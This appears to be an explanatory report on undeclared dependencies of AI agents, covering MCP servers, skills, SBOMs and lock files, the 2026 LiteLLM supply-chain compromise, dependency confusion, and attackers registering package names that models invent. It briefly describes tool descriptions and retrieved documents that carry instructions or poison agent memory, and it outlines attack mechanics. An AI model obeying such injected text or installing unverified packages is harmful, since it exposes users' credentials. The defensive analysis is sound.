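# Undeclared dependencies of AI agents on tools, APIs and other models

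## What AI agents depend on and when a dependency is undeclared

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software that lets it call tools and act on the results. A plain chatbot turns a message into a reply. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system that also keeps state between turns, carries out plans through sequences of actions, and changes things in the world by calling tools or communicating with other agents. For most of this, an agent relies on things its developers did not write. A dependency is anything outside the agent's own code whose change or failure can change what the agent does, such as a software package, a tool server, an instruction file, a search index or another model. A dependency is undeclared when it is missing from the record available to the people who approve or run the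 agent.

Those people need the record to check whether their agent uses a component in which somebody has reported a flaw, and to find out what changed when the agent starts to behave differently. They also need it to tell whether old test results still apply, since a result from March is evidence about the agent they run in June only if the agent has not changed in the relevant respects.

### An expense-claims agent

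A hypothetical agent handles employees' expense claims at a mid-sized company. The company rents the agent's main model, a large language model, from an outside provider. To read receipts, the agent uses a cheaper model from a second provider as a subagent, meaning a second model call that handles part of the main agent's work.

Three MCP servers supply the agent's tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It can run locally or as a remote service. The company's programmers wrote the server that makes entries in the accounting system. An outside firm runs the one that converts currencies on its own machines. The one that sends email is a free program that the company downloaded and runs itself.

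The agent also has a skill that explains how to check a hotel bill against company policy. In the format published by Agent Skills, a skill is a folder containing a text file of instructions called SKILL.md and, optionally, scripts and reference documents. This one includes a short script for the arithmetic. Finally, the agent can search an index of the company's policy documents.

An employee now uploads a PDF scan of a hotel bill from Oslo for 2,140 Norwegian kroner and asks for her money back. The agent's software sends her message to the main model along with the developers' standing instructions, the names and descriptions of all the tools on the three servers, and the name and short description of the skill. The main model passes the scan to the subagent, which returns a date, an amount and a currency. If the subagent misreads 2,140 as 2,410, the payment will be wrong even if every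 later step works correctly.

Because the request matches the skill's description, the main model loads the full instructions and runs the script, which opens the PDF using a free software library. The model then calls the currency server, which relies on a feed of exchange rates that the outside firm buys from somebody else. Next, the model searches the index for the nightly hotel limit in Oslo. The index finds passages by comparing numerical representations of text computed by a separate embedding model. If the index still contains last year's policy, the limit it returns may be last year's. The accounting server records the claim, and the email server notifies her manager.

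The company's diagram of the system would probably show two models, three servers, a skill and an index. But the request also went through an exchange-rate feed, a PDF library and an embedding model, and a change in any of them could have altered the sum. A change in wording could have altered it too. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) points out that an MCP server is more than an installed package, because its tool names, descriptions and parameters directly affect how the agent plans. If the currency firm changed no code but rewrote its tool's description to recommend the tool for all amounts, including those already in euros, the main model might convert some claims twice.

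### Packages, versions and component lists

The company got the PDF library as a package, a bundle of code with a name and a version number. An installer program called a package manager downloaded it from a registry, which is a shared catalogue of packages. The largest registries are public and accept contributions from almost anyone. The library uses a second package to decompress images. This second package is a transitive dependency, meaning a dependency of a dependency, and it was installed without anyone at the company naming it.

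Whoever wrote the skill's script had to state which version of the library it needs. In the notation of npm, the main package manager for JavaScript, "^1.2.3" is a range that accepts version 1.2.3 or any later release below 2.0.0, while "1.2.3" alone pins the library to that exact version. According to npm's documentation, the same list of declared packages should ideally always produce the same installed files, but often it does not. Different installers work slightly differently, a new release may fall within a range, and a dependency's own dependency may have a new version even if the programmer pinned everything on the list. For example, the PDF library can stay at 1.2.3 for a year while the image decompressor it depends on changes every month.

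A lock file closes that gap. npm's *package-lock.json* describes the exact tree of packages that one installation produced, so that later installations can reproduce it, and the Python Packaging User Guide's *pylock.toml Specification* sets out a standard format for the same purpose in Python. Lock files often include a hash of each package, a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if even one byte does. Unlike matching version numbers, which the publisher assigns, matching hashes mean that two files are, for practical purposes, identical, though not that they are safe.

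People who buy, approve or defend software can use a software bill of materials (SBOM) instead of the lock files meant for installers. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, describes an SBOM as "a nested inventory, a list of ingredients". CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which seventeen other agencies co-wrote, specifies that an SBOM should give each component's producer, version, hash and relationship to the others, and include transitive dependencies at every depth. The list should be complete enough that if a package with a newly reported flaw is not on it, a reader can conclude that the flaw does not affect the product.

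An SBOM that meets that standard would list the PDF library and the image decompressor. It could omit SKILL.md, because the guidance lets SBOM authors leave out files that are not code, though they may include security-relevant ones such as configuration files. This is sensible for most software, but in the expense agent that text file helps determine whether the employee is reimbursed. The guidance covers AI software but leaves it to others to define any extra elements such software may need. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has offered a voluntary set since May, including elements for models, datasets and external services. A component list that extends to models, tools and skills is called an agent BOM.

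### Four senses of "undeclared"

Suppose the company does keep a list of the agent's dependencies, and the finance director approves the agent based on it. The list can still mislead her, and the fix depends on how it misleads her.

A component may be *unlisted*, meaning nobody wrote it down. This can easily happen with skills because the Agent Skills format has no field for dependencies. It has only an optional free-text compatibility note of up to 500 characters and the advice that scripts should be self-contained or "clearly document dependencies". *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) observes that the evidence of what a skill needs may therefore be scattered across its metadata, prose and scripts. For example, the expense skill might mention the PDF library in a sentence of its instructions, where a tool that reads package lists would never look. How often this happens has to be measured,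 and researchers have now examined more than a million skills.

Other components are listed but *unversioned*. The company's record might identify the main model only by its family name, which the provider points at the newest release. The exact version of an MCP tool is hard to record because the Model Context Protocol specification defines a tool by its name, description, input format and a few optional fields, none of which is a version number or a hash.

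A third possibility is that the entry was right on the day of approval and the component has changed since. An out-of-date declaration still leaves a dependency undeclared, because the finance director wants to know what is handling claims now, and her record doesn't show it. The protocol openly permits such changes: a server's set of tools "MAY change over time". A server that supports change notices *should* send them to clients that have subscribed, but in technical standards "should" means a recommendation, not a duty. The version of the protocol released in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026) also lets clients keep a copy of the tool list for a period that the server sets, so an agent may work for a while from descriptions that the server has already replaced. The SBOM rules may not cover the change either, because they call for a new SBOM with each new version of the software, and the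 company releases nothing when the currency firm edits a tool on its own machines.

Finally, a dependency is *withheld* when the supplier knows of it but does not disclose it. For example, the second provider may have built its cheap receipt-reading model on top of another company's model without telling customers. The company could have found an unlisted package by searching its own machines, but it can't find this dependency that way, because it reaches the model over a network and never receives a file it could hash. Under CISA's guidance, the author of an SBOM should state whether a missing item is unknown or deliberately withheld, and the recipient may treat the SBOM as incomplete if essential data are withheld. This helps only where the supplier provides an SBOM.

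### Build time and run time

The PDF library becomes part of the agent at build time, when the company assembles and installs the system, and anyone can inspect it before the first claim arrives. The passage about hotel limits in Oslo enters at run time, while the agent is processing a claim, because the main model ran a search and the index returned that passage.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) base their account of agent security in *SoK* on a contrast between traditional software and agents. In traditional software, they argue, a line of code that imports numpy, a mathematics library for Python, resolves to one specific file before deployment. An agent assembles its context as it runs, based on what looks relevant, so documents, tools and APIs (the interfaces through which programs call outside services) become implicit dependencies. In their example, an AI travel agent told to book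 a flight and a hotel for a conference in Berlin searches the web, finds a blog post about a corporate discount available through an outside API, then downloads and runs a Python library that the post suggests. Nobody could have listed the blog or the library beforehand, so they call such a supply chain "non-enumerable".

They draw the line too sharply. Numpy resolves to one specific file only where somebody has locked it, and plenty of ordinary software ships with version ranges. The expense agent is also much more confined than the travel agent. It cannot browse the web, and the company can list every server, skill and index it might use, even though nobody can say in advance which of them a given claim will involve. The two agents differ in their permissions. If the skill's instructions recommend installing any missing library, and the agent may run commands with network access, then the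 expense agent's list is open-ended too.

One can map a confined agent's possible dependencies before deployment. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTFLOW*, wrote a program that does this from source code for agents built with five common frameworks. It produces a graph whose nodes are agents, prompts, models, capabilities such as tools and skills, memory, and control policies such as approval steps. Conventional analysis tools miss many of the links between these nodes because developers create them by, for example, putting a tool's name in a list that the framework interprets later, rather than by having one function call another. In their worked example, a research agent can search the web and hand over to a second agent, which can send email once the approval step allows it. The code shows that a path exists from the web search to the email, but not whether the model will take it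 in a given run, so the graph has to include every route the program permits.

Finding out which route the agent took requires a record of the run. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) proposes such a record for skills, which would list the ones available to the agent, the ones it selected, activated or excluded, and any that were unavailable. Unavailable skills and tools belong in the record because their absence also changes results. If the currency server is down, the main model may use an exchange rate from its training data instead, and the claim will go through with a figure that nobody can trace. Chu describes how a malicious document that an agent retrieves during a routine search can also corrupt its long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later. A log of the later session alone would look normal.

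### From undeclared consumers to undeclared suppliers

Engineers worried about hidden links between models before today's AI agents existed. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) drew on experience at Google to describe the maintenance costs that build up unnoticed around machine learning. One source of these costs is "undeclared consumers". A team makes a model's predictions widely accessible, perhaps just by writing them to a log file, and other teams start using them in their own systems without telling the first team. Any change to the model, even an improvement, then affects systems the first team doesn't know about. The paper recommended access restrictions or formal service agreements, because without barriers, engineers with a deadline will use whatever signal is most convenient.

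Sculley and colleagues described a supplier that does not know who its users are. An undeclared dependency is the same kind of link seen from the user's side, as with the finance director, who does not know who her suppliers are. Often neither side knows about the link. The firm that sells the exchange-rate feed, for example, does not know that an expense agent relies on how the feed rounds.

The same paper also covers the user's side, which it discusses as unstable data dependencies. These are inputs whose behaviour changes over time, for instance because they come from another model that somebody else updates. Even an improvement can do damage, because a system that has always received a slightly wrong input has probably adapted to the error and will produce wrong results when the input is corrected without notice. This could easily happen to the expense agent. Suppose the cheap model used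 to misread decimal commas, and a developer instructed the main model to divide suspiciously large totals by a hundred. Once the provider fixes the misreading, the cheap model will read the bill for a large conference dinner correctly, and the main model will still divide it by a hundred.

To guard against this, Sculley and colleagues recommended keeping a frozen copy of the input until someone has vetted the new version, though they conceded that copies go stale and take effort to maintain. A company that rents its models cannot freeze them itself, but it can ask for a dated version, if the provider offers one, and use it until the provider withdraws it.

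Agents have made the older problem worse in a few respects. The undeclared consumers described in 2015 were engineers, who picked a signal once and left some trace of the choice in their code, whereas tools in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are "model-controlled" by design, so a model can choose among them afresh with every request. A miscalibrated number could mislead the system that received it, but a tool description or a retrieved document can also contain instructions that the model may follow. Taking on a new supplier has also become very easy. MCP's stated design principles include simplicity for people who build servers, and in July 2026 the MCP team reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits. That figure must include a great many automated reinstallations, so it is a poor guide to the number of agents in use, and it doesn't measure how many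 of them come with a list of their dependencies.

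## The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM is a free Python library that lets a program call models from many providers through one interface. Agent developers install it directly or get it as a dependency of frameworks and MCP servers. On 24 March 2026 an attacker published two versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and access keys. One of them reached a developer's laptop within six minutes, through an MCP server that he hadn't chosen to run that morning.

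### A security scanner in the build pipeline

The attack began with Trivy, a scanner that checks software for known flaws. Many projects run it in their build pipelines, the automated servers that test and package each new version. According to Akamai, a group called TeamPCP stole an access token by exploiting a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's pipeline. On 19 March, three weeks after the theft, the group used it to point 76 of the 77 version tags of the component that runs Trivy on GitHub at malicious code. A tag is a label that a project's owner can move to different code, so even users who had named an exact version got the malicious code. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the group also published a malicious release of the scanner itself.

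LiteLLM's pipeline used Trivy without pinning it. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) gives two further reasons why this did so much damage. Every step of the pipeline shared one environment, and the passwords for publishing new releases were stored there permanently. Trivy only needed to read code, but it could therefore read those passwords too. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, call the theft of the passwords through Trivy their "present understanding". The official advisory, forwarded to a security mailing list in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (Schaumann, 2026), states it as fact.

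An ordinary SBOM for LiteLLM would not have listed Trivy, because none of Trivy's code ships with the library. But a change in Trivy changed what LiteLLM's users ran, so for the purposes of this report, Trivy was one of their dependencies.

The attacker uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 at 10:52 directly to PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. The project's GitHub repository had no matching release for either version. Anyone who compared the two sites could have noticed this, but an installer looking for the newest version checks only the registry.

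### How 1.82.8 reached a developer who never asked for it

Callum McMahon is an engineer at FutureSearch, which sells an AI research tool. He uses Cursor, an AI code editor that automatically starts MCP servers on his laptop. One of them was an old, mostly deprecated FutureSearch server. As he explains in FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor*, the editor launched this server through uvx, a command that downloads a Python program and its dependencies and then runs it. The server depended on LiteLLM without specifying a version, so at 10:58 uvx fetched the newest, 1.82.8, as one of 77 packages it installed.

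A code editor restarted a server, and the server's installer fetched the newest available versions of its dependencies because none were pinned. The incident involved neither a bad decision by a model nor instructions hidden in a prompt.

The two malicious versions worked differently. In 1.82.7, the attacker put the harmful code in the part of LiteLLM that runs it as a proxy server, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* concludes that developers who never loaded that part were unaffected. Version 1.82.8 added a .pth file to the folder where Python keeps installed packages. Python runs any code in such files when it starts, so the malware ran whenever any Python program started in that environment, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM. It collected cloud credentials, database passwords, private keys and command history, encrypted them, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's.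 It also tried to install a back door that would survive a restart.

A mistake in the malware led to its discovery. The .pth file launched a second Python process, which also read the file on starting and launched a third, and so on endlessly. McMahon's 48-gigabyte Mac became very slow with 11,000 processes running, and he forced it to shut down at 11:09, while the file meant to hold the back door was still empty.

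He then asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to work out what had happened. The transcript, published in FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack*, shows that its first answer was wrong. McMahon had seen a long list of encoded Python commands, and Claude attributed them to its own normal way of running code. The guess was reasonable, since five copies of Claude Code had been open when the laptop shut down earlier that night. The mistake suggests that malware may be harder to spot wherever agents already run many commands that nobody reads. McMahon did not believe the explanation and kept asking. By 11:40 they had found the .pth file, and at 12:02 FutureSearch published a warning, *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

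### How long the versions were available, and to how many

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) put the exposure at "about 40 minutes". FutureSearch's follow-up analysis used 46 minutes, with the versions withdrawn at 11:25. Neither figure can be right, because McMahon, working in an isolated container, downloaded a fresh copy of 1.82.8 from the registry at 11:58.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 1 hour 19 minutes from upload to the first report of malware, and 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, which stops further downloads. Counting from the upload at 10:39, the first report came at 11:58 and the quarantine at about 13:11. FutureSearch's timeline also gives 11:58 as the time McMahon wrote to PyPI's security team. An NHS Digital alert puts the quarantine at 13:38, about three hours after the upload. PyPI's figure of about two and a half hours is the better one to use because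 it comes from the registry itself.

*Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies* (paddo, 2026) still repeated the 40-minute figure in August. Someone who installed LiteLLM at 12:30 could read that figure and wrongly assume they were safe. LiteLLM's notice warned everyone who had installed the package before 16:00, but its scripts for searching build logs stop at 12:44 by default, so by PyPI's timing they miss about the last 27 minutes of the exposure.

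PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions during the attack. FutureSearch counted fewer, 46,996, because it used a shorter window. Neither count measures the number of victims, because one build server may download the same package many times a day, and 1.82.7 did nothing on many of the machines that received it. PyPI worked out from the download rate and LiteLLM's usual 15 to 20 million installations a week that 40 to 50% of installations were unpinned and took the latest version.

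FutureSearch also found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on LiteLLM. Of these, 2,054 (88%) allowed the malicious versions, mostly because they set a minimum version and no maximum. The count doesn't measure how many people installed one of those packages during the attack, and it leaves out packages that depend on LiteLLM through another package.

On 11 August, the security company CloudSEK published an estimate of the organisations affected, based on stolen data that the attackers had left publicly accessible. paddo reports that it covered more than 2,500 organisations and around 434,000 build pipelines. The pipeline count is more than three times PyPI's count of downloads, so it can't include only pipelines that fetched LiteLLM from PyPI that day. Some pipelines may have shared one downloaded copy, and others may be ones that the stolen credentials could give access to. Ofonagoro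 (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, wrote more cautiously that the releases "may have exposed" these organisations' credentials, and the evidence seems to support no stronger claim.

### What better records would have changed

A record of dependencies could have kept the malicious version off a machine or, failing that, helped people find the machines that had run it and cancel the stolen credentials before anybody used them. Cancelling has to be quick. When attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October, they were testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload, according to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*.

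If FutureSearch had kept a list of the *direct* dependencies of McMahon's editor, it would not have stopped uvx from downloading anything. The list would have named the old MCP server and the other servers beside it, but not LiteLLM, so searching it for "litellm" afterwards would have found nothing. Searching the company's code might have been misleading. McMahon had a project on the same laptop that did use LiteLLM, but it was pinned below 1.77.3 and therefore unaffected. A colleague in a hurry could have seen that version number and wrongly concluded that the laptop was safe.

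That clean project also shows how little a pin protects if it covers only part of a machine. The pin kept the malware out of the project's own packages, but the malware was already running elsewhere on the same machine and could read the project's passwords from disk.

A *full dependency graph* would have shown that the MCP server depended on LiteLLM and accepted any version of it. This would not have blocked the download either, because uvx does not check such a graph. Somebody who read it in February might have pinned the library or deleted the little-used server, though many organisations never read the inventories they collect. The graph would have been more useful after the alarm. From 12:02, anybody with a graph for every machine could have used a single search to list those that might be compromised.

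To show which installations were compromised, and not only which could have been, the graph would need to record the version each one fetched and when. A graph made when the company approved the server would show the version current at that time. But uvx can fetch a different version whenever the editor restarts the server, so the installer has to record the version every time it runs. Few people had such records in March. LiteLLM's scripts instead search the logs of every build job that ran during the window for the two version numbers. They cover build servers on GitHub and GitLab, and would not have found a laptop like McMahon's. He found the package only because his machine had crashed, and it took him 27 minutes even with the infected computer in front of him.

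Of these records, only the *hash-checked lock file* would have prevented the infection of McMahon's machine. If uvx had installed the MCP server from a lock file made before 10:39 that morning, it would have fetched an older version of LiteLLM. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of its proxy server, was unaffected for much the same reason, since its dependencies were pinned.

However, a lock file helps only if the installer uses it and it does not already record the malicious version. FutureSearch points out that a project's lock file protects the project's own builds but not people who install its published package, because the installer then uses the package's looser version ranges. A lock file in the MCP server's own repository would therefore not have protected McMahon. Anyone who refreshed a lock file at noon could have recorded 1.82.8 and its hash, and every later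 check would have passed. The malicious package also contained its own manifest, which listed the .pth file with a correct hash.

Hashes would have added little protection beyond exact version numbers in this incident, because the attacker published new versions and left the old ones unchanged. They matter when someone replaces the file behind an existing version, as TeamPCP had done with Trivy's tags. PyPI advises using both, and warns that the common command *pip freeze*, which records only names and versions, does not produce a real lock file.

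Since everyone has to update eventually, PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore anything published in the last few days. With a three-day cooldown, the installer on McMahon's laptop would have ignored both versions until long after PyPI had removed them. A cooldown also delays fixes, so PyPI recommends letting urgent security fixes through. After the March attack, FutureSearch got into the habit of staying a release or two behind on LiteLLM. It later described a billing fault that it would have avoided by updating, since the fix had been available for three weeks.

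None of these records would have kept the attacker out of LiteLLM itself. FutureSearch argues that PyPI's Trusted Publishers feature would have, because it replaces permanent publishing passwords with short-lived credentials tied to a particular build workflow. This is plausible for the March attack, in which the attacker bypassed the pipeline with a stolen password. LiteLLM adopted the feature, along with isolated build environments and signatures on its Docker images. But on 21 October its own pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version 1.107.0, in LiteLLM's words.

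Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traced the release to a key that the company had accidentally made public in May and never revoked. The key gave access to an experimental platform for running coding agents, which held an unrestricted GitHub token belonging to the owner of the company's account. The attacker used the token to point the release pipeline at a malicious repository, then let it run. The package was on PyPI for about two hours. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to Martin's report. A lock file from the day before would have kept the package out, as in March, but a check that the release came from LiteLLM's pipeline would have passed.

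## Dependency confusion and names invented by models

In a dependency confusion attack, the attacker publishes a package on a public registry under a name that someone else's installer will request. This doesn't require stealing a real project's credentials, as the LiteLLM attackers had to do to publish under its name. Researchers described the technique years before coding agents became common, and agents have added a variant that uses package names invented by models.

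### How an installer confuses two registries

Many companies write packages for internal use and keep them on a private registry. Suppose the company with the expense agent has one called hotel-limits, at version 1.4. The company's installer also uses the public registry, because hotel-limits depends on free packages there. If an outsider publishes another hotel-limits on the public registry as version 99.0, the installer finds two packages with the same name and has to select one.

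Pip, the standard Python installer, favours the outsider's package if the company has simply added its private registry as an extra source. *PEP 708* (Stufft, 2023) describes how pip chooses. Pip lists every file with the right name on all the registries. It drops any built for a different kind of machine and, if the company uses a lock file, any that don't match the hashes in it. Then it takes the best match "irrespective of which repository it came from". This is normally the file with the highest version number, so pip installs the outsider's version 99.0.

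In February 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan showed that many companies were vulnerable to dependency confusion. TechTarget reported that he first gave a package on npm's public registry the same name as one of PayPal's internal packages, and PayPal's servers installed his version and ran his code. He then found many more internal names on GitHub and repeated the test with Python and Ruby packages. SecurityWeek reported that more than 35 organisations were vulnerable, including Apple, Microsoft, Netflix and Uber. They had permitted such testing, and Willison (2021) noted that Birsan earned over $130,000 in rewards for reporting the flaw.

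Whether the highest-version rule is a flaw in pip remains contested. The US government's vulnerability catalogue, the NVD, lists the rule as *CVE-2018-20225* but marks the entry as disputed. Pipenv's *Specifying Package Indexes* quotes pip's documentation, which calls the extra-source option "unsafe" for private packages.

An attacker used the method in December 2022 against PyTorch, a free library for building machine-learning models. PyTorch's daily test builds depended on a package called torchtriton, which the project kept on its own registry. The attacker registered the same name on PyPI, where nobody had claimed it. According to PyTorch (2022), people who used pip to install the test build on Linux between 25 and 30 December got the attacker's torchtriton. It contained a program that collected environment variables, login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory and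 sent them to the attacker. The program ran only if code loaded torchtriton, which PyTorch does not do by default. The stable releases were unaffected. The project renamed its package pytorch-triton and put a dummy package on PyPI to reserve the new name.

Stufft's proposal would make installers stop with an error when the same name turns up on two registries, unless the registries declare that both are the same project. The Python community has accepted it only provisionally, until PyPI, one other registry and pip implement it. Some newer installers have already changed their default, including uv, whose uvx command brought LiteLLM onto McMahon's laptop. Astral's *Package indexes* explains that uv goes through the registries in order, with PyPI last, and stops at the first one that has the name. A company that lists its private registry would therefore get its own hotel-limits, even if an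 outsider gave the one on PyPI a higher version number. But if the private registry does not have the name, uv continues to PyPI.

### react-codeshift

A language model asked for a package sometimes gives a plausible name for one that does not exist. Anyone can then register that name and wait for a model to suggest it to another person or agent. This is called *slopsquatting*, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) attributes to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

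*Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, by Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, traces the invented name "react-codeshift" to a single commit, or batch of changes, on GitHub. A model apparently merged the names of two real tools that rewrite JavaScript code automatically: jscodeshift, which is general, and react-codemod, which is for programs built with the React library. The commit, on 17 October 2025, added 47 model-written skills to a public repository, apparently without human review. At least two of the skills contained instructions for agents to run *npx react-codeshift* (npx is npm's counterpart to uvx).

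People then copied the skills. About a hundred copies of the repository kept the file in the same place, one user added it to more than 30 of their own repositories, and somebody translated it into Japanese. Another person replaced npx with a rival command but kept the invented name. By 14 January 2026, 237 repositories contained the name. Eriksen registered it that day and published an empty package under it.

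The package had about 74 downloads on the first day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3. Automated scanners and mirrors usually download a new package 60 to 100 times on its first day and then mostly stop, so Eriksen inferred that the later downloads came from agents following the skill. The npm counter can't confirm this because it doesn't record who ran the command, and a developer who pasted it from the skill would be counted the same way.

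Careless documentation was already leading to downloads of unclaimed package names before models added to the problem. For his earlier *npx Confusion*, Eriksen registered 128 names that appeared in documentation or scripts but that nobody had published, and counted 121,539 downloads in seven months. The most popular was openapi-generator-cli, a natural guess at the name of a real tool that npm lists as @openapitools/openapi-generator-cli. It had 3,994 downloads in one week, compared with about a dozen in five days for react-codeshift.

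Agents that loaded these skills had an undeclared dependency on react-codeshift, which was named only in the skills' text. Anyone who tried to declare it before 14 January would have discovered the mistake, because it had no producer, version or hash to enter. From that day on, the entry would have looked complete, and only someone who questioned the unfamiliar producer would have noticed a problem.

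### How often models invent package names

Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often models invent package names, using 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, the commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned, and the open models invented 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same programming questions to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. A program extracted the package names from install commands and import lines. In November, Churilov looked up each doubtful name on PyPI or npm by two methods, in two rounds at least twelve hours apart, and counted a name as invented only if no such package existed when the model wrote it. These results replace the paper's earlier figures, which wrongly counted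 some correct import lines and existing packages as invented.

The five models invented between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they mentioned, and between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented name. The best of them did no better than the best model of 2024. The open model, DeepSeek V3.2, had caught up with the commercial ones at 4.8%, but smaller models may not have. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named were invented. A company that uses a small model as a cheap subagent may see a rate closer to that.

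Churilov's rates could be too low, because the questions have been public since January 2025 and the models may have trained on them. They could also be too high for agents, which can search a registry before writing anything. The rates don't count cases where a model named a real package but the wrong one.

All five models invented the same 104 names. More than half of these differ from a real package's name by a single character. Churilov suggests that the models learned them from the same tutorials, some of which refer to a package by an informal name. A shared name is more useful to an attacker than other invented names because one registration can reach customers of four AI companies.

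Churilov also found, partly by accident, that people register some of these names. He had meant to show the list of shared names only to PyPI and a security company, but it became public on 30 April and stayed public for six months. In that time, somebody registered 1 of the 104 names on the list and 24 of the 2,178 invented names that were not on it, or about 1% of each. Publication seems to have made no difference, though the groups were so small that the study could reliably detect only a rise to about 10%.

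At least one of the 25 new packages carried malware. Another was empty, and a third was openly labelled as reserving the name. Nobody inspected the contents of the other 22. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which malware had once been published, even though the registries had removed it.

Registering names in bulk costs an attacker almost nothing, so the 1% could rise quickly. In August, attackers published nearly 800 malicious packages on npm in 48 hours. In *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, Loupia (2026) linked the packages' plausible names to the names that models invent, though plausible names can deceive people just as well.

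### Invented skills and repositories

Agents also install skills and download whole repositories, and the measured rates of invented names are far higher for these. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skills That Don't Exist*, used 15,000 prompts to ask four models and eight agent set-ups to recommend skills. A third of the prompts were real questions from developer forums, and the rest described popular skills, for which a correct answer existed. They counted a recommended name as invented if it appeared in no skill registry and no SKILL.md file on GitHub.

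Every system invented names. The share ranged from 6.5% to 62.0%, and averaged 36.0% for models alone and 36.9% for agents. It was higher for the forum questions (43.1%) than for the descriptions (29.4%), presumably because many of the questions had no suitable skill and the right answer was "none". Most of the systems could search the web, and the researchers told them to do so before recommending anything, but this didn't help much. A search for an invented skill called file-system-operations returns many pages about file system operations, which a model can easily mistake for confirmation that the skill exists.

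Some of the study's counts are inconsistent. The invented names reported for the twelve systems add up to 18,338, but the paper also reports only 5,669 distinct invented names, of which 410 came from more than one system. Even if each of the twelve systems had produced all 410, the total could not exceed 10,179. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the finding that every system invented names.

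The address of a GitHub repository includes its owner, but people usually ask for a project by name alone, so the model has to supply the owner. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked six models for the command to download each of 15 repositories, 100 times per model. The models gave a wrong address 0.9% of the time for five famous repositories created between 2013 and 2018, and 92.4% of the time for ten created in 2025. In 27% of the answers about the recent repositories, the owner did not exist, so anybody could have registered the name.

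Agents give correct addresses much more often when they search the web first. In tests with Cursor's command-line agent, 93.4% of addresses were correct when the agent had searched and 0.9% when it had not, but it skipped the search in about a third of runs. Running in this agent, Claude Opus 4.5 got every address right, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely searched and was wrong 71.5% of the time.

The same team asked OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people run on their own machines, to install 14 skills by their marketplace display titles. In 127 of 140 attempts, the assistant turned the title into an identifier that nobody had registered. The researchers had picked skills whose titles and identifiers were easy to confuse, so this rate is not an estimate for skills in general.

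### Why these rates are so much higher

Training data has included text about popular packages for years. Anthropic published the skills standard only in December 2025, after most of the models that Yuan and colleagues tested had been trained, and many of the repositories in the other study were also too new to be in the models' training data. The contrast between 0.9% and 92.4% is good evidence for this explanation, because the models and the task were the same. The evidence is imperfect, since the old repositories were also among the most famous on GitHub.

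The tasks also differ. A model writing code can choose its packages, so most of those it mentions will be ones it knows well. When asked for the owner of a particular repository, a model has to produce one exact and often arbitrary name, and a near miss counts as a failure.

Part of the gap arises because Churilov reports percentages of all mentions, while Yuan and colleagues report percentages of distinct names. If a model correctly recommends one skill 99 times and invents another once, 1% of its recommendations are invented but 50% of its distinct names are. Real names probably recur more often than invented ones. When Yuan and colleagues kept only names that at least two systems had produced, they lost 92.8% of the invented names but only 55.2% of the real ones. Their rate would probably be lower if measured per recommendation, but the underlying counts are needed to calculate by how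 much.

### From an invented name to an installed package

An invented name does no harm while nobody has registered it, because the installation fails. A rough estimate of how often it would succeed can start from 1,000 package mentions by a model with DeepSeek V3.2's rate of 4.8%. If 1% of invented names get registered, then

1,000 × 0.048 × 0.01 ≈ 0.5

of those mentions lead to a newly registered package, or one in about 2,000.

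The 4.8% is a share of mentions and the 1% is a share of distinct names, so multiplying them assumes that attackers are no more likely to register common invented names than rare ones. The 1% also covers only about six months, and registrations accumulate.

Most importantly, a registered package may be harmless, and a model may mention a package without anyone installing it. Only one of the 2,282 invented names is known to have received malware after the tests. Using that share instead of 1% lowers the result to about 0.02 per 1,000 mentions, or one in nearly 50,000. This is closer to a minimum, given the 22 packages that nobody inspected. Models also repeat invented names (Claude Haiku 4.5 used only 605 names in 1,098 invented mentions), so the hits would come in clusters. One company's agents might ask for the same malicious package every week while another's never do.

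### Existence checks, approved lists and private registries

Checking that a package exists before installing it, as is usually advised, does little to protect against names invented by models. The check passes if an attacker has registered the name, and if nobody has, the installer would have reported an error anyway.

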